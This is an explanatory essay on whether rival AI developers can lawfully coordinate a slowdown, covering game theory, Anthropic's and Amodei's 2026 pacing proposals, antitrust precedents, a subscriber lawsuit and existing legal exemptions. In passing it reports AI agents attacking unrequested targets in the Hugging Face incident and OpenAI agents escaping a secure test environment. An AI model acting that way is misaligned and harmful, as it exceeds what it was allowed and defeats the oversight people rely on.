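| **A carries on** | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by carrying on. It gets 11 instead of 10 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if B carries on. The same is true for B, so both carry on and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 10 they could have had by slowing down together. A firm that carries on alone gains 5 from new business and loses 4 to added risk. When both carry on, neither gains any business and each loses 8 to the risk from both.

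Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, as does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A developer in the table carries on even when it is certain that its rival will slow down, so meeting to exchange assurances would not be enough. That makes the problem harder than the one the exchanges had in 1988.

Verification changes the choice because it lets each firm hold back only as long as the other does. Suppose the figures in the table are monthly, and a firm that catches its rival cheating returns to full speed. Over a year of joint restraint, each firm gets 120. If A cheats and B finds out after one month, A gets 11 for that month and 2 for each of the other eleven, or 33 in all. If B never finds out, A gets 132. A gains from cheating only if it can hide it for nearly the whole year.

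This arithmetic assumes that B can catch up after discovering the cheating, which may be false in AI. A developer that secretly built a system able to improve itself might be too far ahead to catch by the time anyone noticed, and B's threat to resume work would then not deter cheating. Inspectors would therefore need to detect a breach within weeks and see research inside the company as well as finished products.

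The example also depends on how much of the danger a firm attributes to its own work. If carrying on added 6 to A's expected losses instead of 4, A would do better to slow down regardless of what B did. Anyone who describes the risks as grave can therefore expect to be asked why they do not simply stop. Anthropic has answered that stopping alone would remove little of the danger. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) quotes at length an essay in which the company argued that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. If the least cautious firms caught up, everyone might be less safe. The argument is reasonable, but any developer that thinks it is more careful than the others can use it.

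In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes what a firmer arrangement might involve. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and, when a model fails, pause certain work on it. Other developers would be notified and pause related work of their own. They would all then study the capability and add precautions, and resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. In stricter versions, the developers sign an agreement,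 or each contracts with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Judging by the table, the loosest version would be the least likely to last.

### Anthropic's essay and the July statement

Anthropic's essay of 4 June 2026 was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. The company said that AI could not yet do this, but that its model Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. Anthropic feared that small faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

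Anthropic thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". It did not promise to stop, but it expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The company acknowledged that no existing institution had the authority and technical skill to decide when a model was too dangerous to build. These conditions are sensible, but together they made it unlikely that Anthropic would have to pause soon.

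The next call came from people who work at several competing companies. They published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By that evening it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the programmer akrolsmir (2026). It had 1,324 when another programmer, Simon Willison, wrote about it a few days later.

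Many of the signatories were senior. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and four of his co-founders. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, so their employers took on no obligation, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

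*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a letter whose signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They thought society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to create technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

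That is a request for research and diplomacy. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down or ask officials to bring the companies together. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

Their published comments also show that they agreed on little else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, which is close to the 1988 executive order's search for "private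 sector solutions".

### What Amodei asked for in September

Amodei made a more specific request on 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

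He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to act as agents or to deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling more powerful systems. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He defined pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. Training and technical progress would continue.

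His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the firm was keeping its safety commitments and would report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

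Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. This would give the two firms in the table the verification they lack, but only if rivals also let evaluators in.

Amodei wrote that it would be useful for the US government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Officials would not have to take part, but they would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", a limited exemption from antitrust law.

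Government could mediate talks among AI developers or only enable them. A mediator calls the firms together, runs the meetings and perhaps proposes terms, as the Working Group did with the trading halts. To enable the talks, government would only need to give the firms legal permission, and they could then meet without any official present. The Working Group is a model for mediating but not for enabling, because it had no power to grant an antitrust waiver and its founding order did not exempt the firms it consulted from antitrust law.

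Amodei's own example from finance was the supervisors who work inside banks, and he used it to argue for the evaluators, not the talks. The Working Group is still a relevant comparison because he was asking officials to help competitors agree on restraint after a frightening event, and the US government set up the group, a standing committee, for much the same purpose after the 1987 crash.

The other leading developers replied within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 am, and about an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 pm Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access. At 7 pm Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that "the direction is correct" but "the details need working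 through".

None of them had defined "slow", and only Altman had matched the commitment on evaluators. Still, the four companies supported the idea publicly in their replies, which none had done after the open letter of 2023.

Two days later Altman disagreed with Amodei about what had to come first. He welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements but did not think OpenAI needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. By 18 September four subscribers had sued the companies over these exchanges. If the three developers could talk for weeks without a convener, they did not need officials just to bring them together. They might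 still need officials to make an agreement lawful, check that everyone kept it, or bring in a firm that refused.

Chinese competition would also limit how much an American agreement could slow development. Amodei warned that developers in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because beyond that the Chinese would pull ahead. A pause of the length he wanted would depend partly on people in China, whom American officials cannot convene as they can American firms.

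By November, Amodei was asking for more than talks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors, and pace frontier progress more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had encouraged other companies to take similar steps. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although in June Anthropic had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. He may have meant only to reject a general halt, but anyone convening the developers would need to know which of these measures they were there to discuss.

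### Whether the companies mean it

Critics suspect that the developers want protection from competition or from stricter laws. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), a Washington Monthly article that sets out another way to structure safety talks, calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the episode was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by an industry to control the rules it must follow. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

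Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the most detailed case. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic". The company was leading the race, so a slower one would suit it. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it wanted the government to require testing that it already did. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors can do their job because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. AI evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, would earn a fraction of what its engineers earn, and may soon apply for jobs there.

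The companies reply mainly by citing what they have given up. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had many times sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In September he had noted that the company kept calling for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. Altman announced on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. President Trump, who opposed the proposals, found them hard to explain as self-interest and asked why industry leaders would want rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

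The account of past sacrifices comes from Amodei himself, and a share sale can be delayed for several reasons. Admitting evaluators is a real concession, but it does not slow anything down. Karpf's objection to the evaluators is strong, and it supports giving their job to people with legal powers. Amodei reached the same conclusion when he proposed legislation.

The companies' motives matter less than they seem to, because a sincere developer and a cynical one could make the same request. Both firms in the table gain by slowing down together, and they would also gain if AI posed no danger and they only wanted to spend less on competing. Members of a price-fixing cartel are in the same position, since each profits if all hold back and each is tempted to cheat. But a cartel's customers pay more and get nothing for it, whereas a slowdown that prevented a disaster would benefit even people who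 had never paid for AI.

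## Does a government invitation protect rivals from antitrust law?

An invitation from officials does not in itself protect competitors from antitrust law. If rivals make an unlawful agreement at a regulator's request, the Justice Department can still prosecute them and their customers can still sue. The rivals are safe if a statute exempts or requires what they do, or if a regulator supervises it so closely that antitrust suits would interfere with the regulator's work. The stock exchanges had that kind of supervision when they adopted common trading halts in 1988, but AI developers had nothing comparable when they began discussing a slowdown in 2026.

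### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The section applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model does not violate it, even if the delay hurts customers.

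Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The classic example is a 1918 case involving the Chicago Board of Trade, which later took part in the trading halts. The Supreme Court upheld the exchange's rule fixing the price at which members could buy certain grain overnight. The rule covered only part of the day's trade, and the Court thought it drew more business into the public session, where buyers competed openly.

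Under the per se rule, a court finds an agreement illegal without considering whether it had benefits. The rule covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide customers or territories, or limit output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said it ordinarily treats price-fixing and output limits this way because they are so likely to harm competition.

The choice of test often decides the case. The penalties make companies cautious. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and collect the whole sum from any one conspirator. If ten million subscribers each lost $20, their $200 million in losses would become $600 million in damages. State attorneys general can sue too, and as Felstead pointed out in June 2026, a lenient federal policy does not bind them.

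An agreement to delay AI models resembles a limit on output because customers get fewer new products, or get them later, than they would under competition. Such an agreement matters even if the developers don't fix prices. If four developers all hold back their next models for a year, none of them has to fear losing subscribers to another's better model, and each can keep charging the same price for an older one.

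In 1969 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to delay installing them. The companies settled that year without admitting liability. The alleged delay prolonged pollution, whereas AI developers say they want a delay to make their products safer.

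### Safety as a defence

A good purpose may not protect rivals from antitrust law. The main precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which prevented clients from comparing bids. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public.

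The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. Congress had already decided that competition was good for customers, and courts could not reopen that decision industry by industry. The Court said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

This is awkward for AI developers, whose central argument is that competition pushes each of them to move faster than is safe. Felstead doubts that a court would accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. He sees a possible distinction because the risks of advanced AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have bought nothing from the developers. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause that outsiders monitored and that began only when a model failed a test. But a bridge collapse can also kill people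 who had no part in buying the bridge, and the Court held in 1978 that the risk to public safety did not change its analysis.

Developers would do better to argue that a common standard makes competition work. Most buyers cannot tell how safe a model is, just as most patients cannot judge a dentist's claims. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court told a lower court to look more closely at a dental association's limits on advertising, because the limits might have protected patients from misleading claims. The same reasoning could support a shared standard for testing models and publishing the results. It gives much less support to a year-long halt in research, which takes products away from buyers without helping them judge safety.

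A delay might also be lawful as part of a joint project. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to a restriction that a legitimate collaboration reasonably needs. For example, if two developers tested each other's unreleased models, they might be able to agree not to release either model until the tests were done.

Most other cooperation on safety carries less risk. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety research would probably survive an antitrust challenge. But while cooperating, the companies could not safely share release dates or pricing plans, or agree that one would serve businesses and the other consumers. Nor could they set a minimum price for their safest models, even to pay for safety research.

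### Informal approval is no shield

The Supreme Court addressed encouragement from officials in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the mid-1930s, small refiners in the Midwest were selling surplus gasoline very cheaply. The major oil companies arranged to each buy the surplus from particular refiners, which kept it off the open market and held prices up.

The companies had been working with federal officials under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, a New Deal law that let industries write codes of conduct. Codes that the president approved were exempt from antitrust law. The president had not approved the buying programme, and it continued after the Supreme Court struck down the system of codes in May 1935.

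When the Justice Department prosecuted the companies, they argued that officials had known about the programme and supported its aims. The Court upheld the convictions. It held that even if government employees had "winked at" the buying "or tacitly approved" it, the companies had no immunity because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

A Treasury secretary who invited AI developers to agree on a slowdown would leave them in much the same position. So would a committee modelled on the Working Group, since a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by executive order. An official invitation would still offer some protection in practice, because the Justice Department is less likely to prosecute companies for doing what another part of the government has asked. But customers could still sue, and the next administration might be more willing to prosecute.

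Cooperating with regulators gave some financial firms little protection from antitrust claims over other conduct. In 2015, 12 banks, the data company Markit and the derivatives industry's trade association agreed to pay about $1.86 billion to settle claims that they had conspired to keep credit default swaps from trading on exchanges. They admitted no wrongdoing. Several of the banks had been among the dealers that the New York Fed called in during 2005 over a backlog of unconfirmed trades, but the claims were unrelated to the work of clearing it.

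State governments have more freedom to displace federal antitrust law. Under a doctrine that dates from 1943, a state can replace competition with regulation if it declares that policy clearly and its officials actively supervise the private parties who carry it out. California could in principle try this with the developers based there, but it would have to actually regulate them and could expect a legal challenge over the effect on other states.

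### Why the exchanges stood on safer ground

Securities exchanges have sometimes escaped antitrust law even for fixing prices. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor challenged the fixed commissions that the exchange's members charged on smaller trades. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the exchange. Congress had given the SEC power over commission rates, and the agency had spent years reviewing them. Applying antitrust law could have subjected exchanges to conflicting orders from the courts and the SEC, so the Court inferred that Congress meant the securities laws to prevail.

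Having a regulator did not by itself protect the exchange from antitrust law in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had told its members to cut their private wires to a Texas broker and refused to tell him why. The SEC had no power to review that decision, so the broker could sue under the antitrust laws.

The Court restated the test in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), in which investors accused leading investment banks of colluding over sales of newly issued shares. It considered whether a regulator had legal authority over the conduct and had used it, whether antitrust and securities law might make conflicting demands, and whether the conduct was central to what the securities laws regulate. All of these factors counted against the investors, who lost even though the SEC disapproved of the alleged conduct. The Court worried that banks would avoid lawful cooperation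 if juries around the country had to distinguish it from the unlawful kind.

The stock exchanges' trading halts of 1988 would very probably have passed this test. Each exchange filed its rule with the SEC, which could reject it. An investor who sued because he could not sell during a halt would have been asking a court to punish the exchange for following a rule the SEC had approved. The Working Group's recommendation would not have protected the exchanges without that approval.

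The futures exchanges had a less certain defence. Futures law requires the CFTC to take account of antitrust policy, and in 1985 a federal appeals court allowed an antitrust claim over the manipulation of potato futures. That conduct was also illegal under futures law, so the two laws did not conflict. Even without that defence, a short halt to keep trading orderly would have had a good chance of surviving the rule of reason, under which the Supreme Court upheld the Chicago Board of Trade's overnight price rule in 1918.

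No federal regulator reviews AI developers' joint rules on release or pace the way the SEC reviews exchanges' rules. Officials did delay particular models in 2026, but asking one company to wait is different from having legal authority over an agreement among rivals. To give developers the antitrust protection that exchanges have, Congress would have to create that authority, and an agency would have to use it.

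### Asking for rules together

Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), which concerned a publicity campaign by railroads for laws that would hurt truckers. AI developers can therefore lobby together for mandatory pacing or for an antitrust exemption.

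That freedom does not cover what they do in the meantime. In 1988 the Court ruled against a maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. The company and its allies had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. Many states and cities routinely adopted the code, but rigging the association's vote did not count as petitioning the government, because the association was not part of the government.

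In 1990 the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers wanted legislation, but they tried to get it by jointly withholding their services. AI developers could ask Congress to slow them all down, but they would take a serious antitrust risk if they agreed to stop work until it did.

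### Coordinated pausing in four versions

The legal risk depends on who makes the promise, as Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme illustrates. Under the scheme, when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others pause similar work too. Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each of the scheme's four versions.

| Version | What holds developers to the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
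|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable; a court might apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Some, but with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None, because developers are obeying the law |

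The auditor makes the arrangement easier to defend, particularly if it is independent and applies objective tests that leave it little discretion. But a court can find a common plan even when each company signs a separate contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, even without proof that they had spoken to each other, because each knew the plan depended on joint action and went along with it. Developers who signed with the same auditor would also know that their plan depended on joint action, and one company's failed test would reduce another's output.

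Even a voluntary pause can become an agreement. A company that announces a pause and carries it out regardless of what its rivals do has acted alone. If it offers to pause provided that they do too, and they accept, they have probably made an agreement. Anthropic came close to such an offer in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so.

OpenAI's charter raises a similar difficulty. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that the rival would presumably have to consent to its help. Keeping the promise might therefore require competitors to agree to limit output.

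Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause effective are also evidence a plaintiff would use to show that developers had conspired. These features are firm commitments, notice of failed tests, ways for developers to check on each other, and penalties for cheating. The voluntary version avoids the problem only because it lacks them. A legal requirement could include all of them without creating a conspiracy.

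### Buist v. Anthropic

Four AI subscribers filed the first lawsuit over pacing on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay calling for it. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The four are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, as they do.

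The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want treble damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, which the complaint says was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They present Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies that day as the acceptance, and OpenAI's later statement about its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the confirmation.

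Stan reported that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for one as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not need to under the precedent set by the engineers' case.

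The plaintiffs also do not object to developers lobbying Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case therefore depends on whether the companies made an agreement among themselves.

Plaintiffs will find it difficult to prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust complaint has had to include facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay only in general terms, and neither said what his company would delay or for how long. Plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit*, but the film distributors in that case had received specific terms and acted on them.

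The weeks of contact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are better evidence. But OpenAI did not name SpaceXAI as a participant, and the three companies may have discussed outside evaluators or testing methods, which would carry much less legal risk. Asking for a waiver is weak evidence of guilt, because a careful company would ask for one before acting.

The subscribers must also show that they lost something. They would have to establish which improvements would have arrived sooner without the alleged agreement. A developer that did slow down could respond that it had its own reasons, such as an accident in its systems, and did not act because of a pact. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

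The companies had not commented when Huamani reported on the suit the day after it was filed. Defendants in such cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. If the judge refuses, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about the talks, which may reveal more than the complaint does. Even lawyers who expect to win therefore have a reason to keep their company out of such talks.

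### Legal routes that already exist

Developers have existing alternatives to an untested agreement or a new act of Congress. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* compares several of them (Felstead, 2026), and the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers another.

| Route | What it provides | Could it cover a joint pause? | Does it protect against private suits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of a specific plan | Possibly | No |
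| Agency guidelines | General advice on how enforcers judge collaborations | Only if new ones said so | No |
| Research joint venture statute | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | No | Partly |
| Cybersecurity information-sharing exemption | Freedom to exchange information about cyber threats | No | Yes, while in force |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A defence for companies in an approved agreement | Possibly | Yes |

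A company that wants a business review letter describes a plan to the Justice Department and asks whether the department would sue. The department can say it has no present intention of suing, decline to state a view, or warn that it might sue. It can act quickly in an emergency. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the department took only days to clear a plan by medical suppliers to work with the government on distributing protective equipment. But those suppliers wanted to get more goods to hospitals, and a plan to hold back products would be much harder to approve.

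The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines presumed that some collaborations were lawful, such as those whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of a market. They presumed the same of joint research if at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead thinks these presumptions would have been little help to frontier developers, because they are too few and too large. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several respondents have asked for protection for work on AI safety.

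The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a research statute in 1984, gives joint ventures more solid protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government face only single damages. The act covers testing models and exchanging research, so it would suit developers who wanted to design safety tests together. It does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of the partners' products. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

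The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures. A developer could probably use the exemption to warn others how an AI agent had broken into a computer network, but not to tell them that a model could help design a biological weapon. The exemption lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and then extended it to 30 September 2026, so anything shared after that date will be protected only if Congress renews it again.

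The Law Reform Institute has drafted a broader version for AI, which Felstead supports. It would exempt companies that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The exemption would clearly cover warnings between developers, but a court might not regard a promise to stop work as either information or assistance.

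Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to what Amodei requested. It lets the government bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement and gives them a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The defence covers the talks as well as the resulting agreement. Other parts of the act expire unless Congress renews them, but section 708 is permanent.

Congress attached strict conditions:

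1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, must find a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.
2. An official to whom the president has delegated the task must consult the attorney general and the FTC's chair before approaching companies, and the attorney general must approve.
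3. A government official chairs the meetings at which companies develop the agreement. The Justice Department and the FTC attend, and somebody must keep a full transcript.
4. The government announces each of these meetings at least seven days ahead. Outsiders can attend unless officials have legal grounds to close it, and can submit their views.
5. Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsoring official must certify that it is necessary, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose.
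6. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

A company loses the defence if it goes beyond the agreement or uses it as cover for breaking antitrust law, and it has to prove that it complied.

The Working Group had none of these powers when it consulted exchanges and firms. A group of officials that used section 708 could offer developers real legal protection, and the transcripts would make it harder for them to slip into discussing prices. But the agreements are voluntary, so the government could not use one to force a developer to join. Officials have mainly used the section to secure supplies, such as shipping for the military and medical goods during the pandemic, and a court might question whether an agreement to produce less of something serves national defence. Companies also cannot start the process themselves, because only the government can call the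 meetings.

### The dispute over an exemption

The Trump administration has shown little interest in giving AI companies a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.

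In September, Amodei publicly asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Companies with such a waiver could discuss what a pause would require without fearing a lawsuit over the meeting, but they would need much broader protection to carry out a pause they had agreed on. Opponents of an exemption often mean the broader kind, although protecting talks could also help companies collude if nobody supervised the talks.

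Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He did not name Anthropic, and he stressed that this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set the government's AI policy.

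Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. Regulation can burden a small newcomer more than an established company, and an exemption would also let the established companies cooperate. Developers could reply that they need both regulation and an exemption because legislation takes years and they want to begin sooner. But if Congress ordered them to slow down, they would not need an exemption to obey.

Ferguson may be more open to guidance. As a commissioner in December 2024, he voted against withdrawing the guidelines on collaboration without a replacement. Earlier in 2026, some senators went further and secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No exemption was in force when the subscribers sued in September.

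Hanley and Rao write on antitrust for the Open Markets Institute, a group opposed to concentrated corporate power. They reject an antitrust exemption but want a structure for discussing safety until Washington has what they regard as real leadership. Companies that meet under existing antitrust law commonly fix the agenda in advance, have lawyers attend, and keep prices and product plans out of the discussion. These precautions would suit talks about testing or incidents, but they would not work for talks about the pace of development, because developers would need to know each other's plans for their next products.

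Experts surveyed by the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, mostly opposed an exemption too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the Chamber asked them how the law should treat rival AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several contributors suggested business review letters, and one urged prompt replies.

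Contributors disagreed about whether existing law could handle a safety agreement among AI developers. One thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could deal with legitimate cooperation, but warned of "a long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another replied that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, officials could offer guidance on joint testing but would have little legal scope to approve a pause. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep their models safe.

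The Chamber chose the contributors and did not say how many replied, so the survey is a poor measure of opinion among antitrust lawyers in general. The guidance the contributors favoured would also leave developers open to private lawsuits. It would tell companies what federal enforcers intend to do, but it would not have prevented the four subscribers from suing.

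## How do Washington's AI groups of 2026 compare with the Working Group?

Between April and October 2026, the US government privately warned bank chiefs about a dangerous AI model, set up reviews of new models before release, formed a group to share information about software vulnerabilities, signed a safety accord with six companies and created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. President Reagan created the Working Group in 1988 as a standing committee of the regulators who already supervised the firms concerned. AI developers have no such regulators, and none of the 2026 efforts is a committee of this kind. The Super Intelligence Force comes closest, and its chairman belonged to the Working Group when he ran the SEC.

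### The warning to the banks in April

On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview. In internal tests, this Anthropic model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including one that nobody had noticed for 27 years. Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public, and instead gave selected firms supervised access under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did.

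The chief executives of Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs attended the meeting, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article by the law student Ovais Rehman Shah on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive could not attend, but his bank already had access to the model. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve issued no rules, published no account of the meeting and would not answer reporters' questions.

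Bessent and Powell were two of the Working Group's four members, but they seem to have called the meeting without the other two. The meeting resembled the New York Fed's telephone calls of October 1987, because each bank could act on the warning without agreeing on anything with its rivals. Each bank also had its own reasons to repair its software. The meeting therefore provides little evidence about whether officials could get competing AI developers to hold back.

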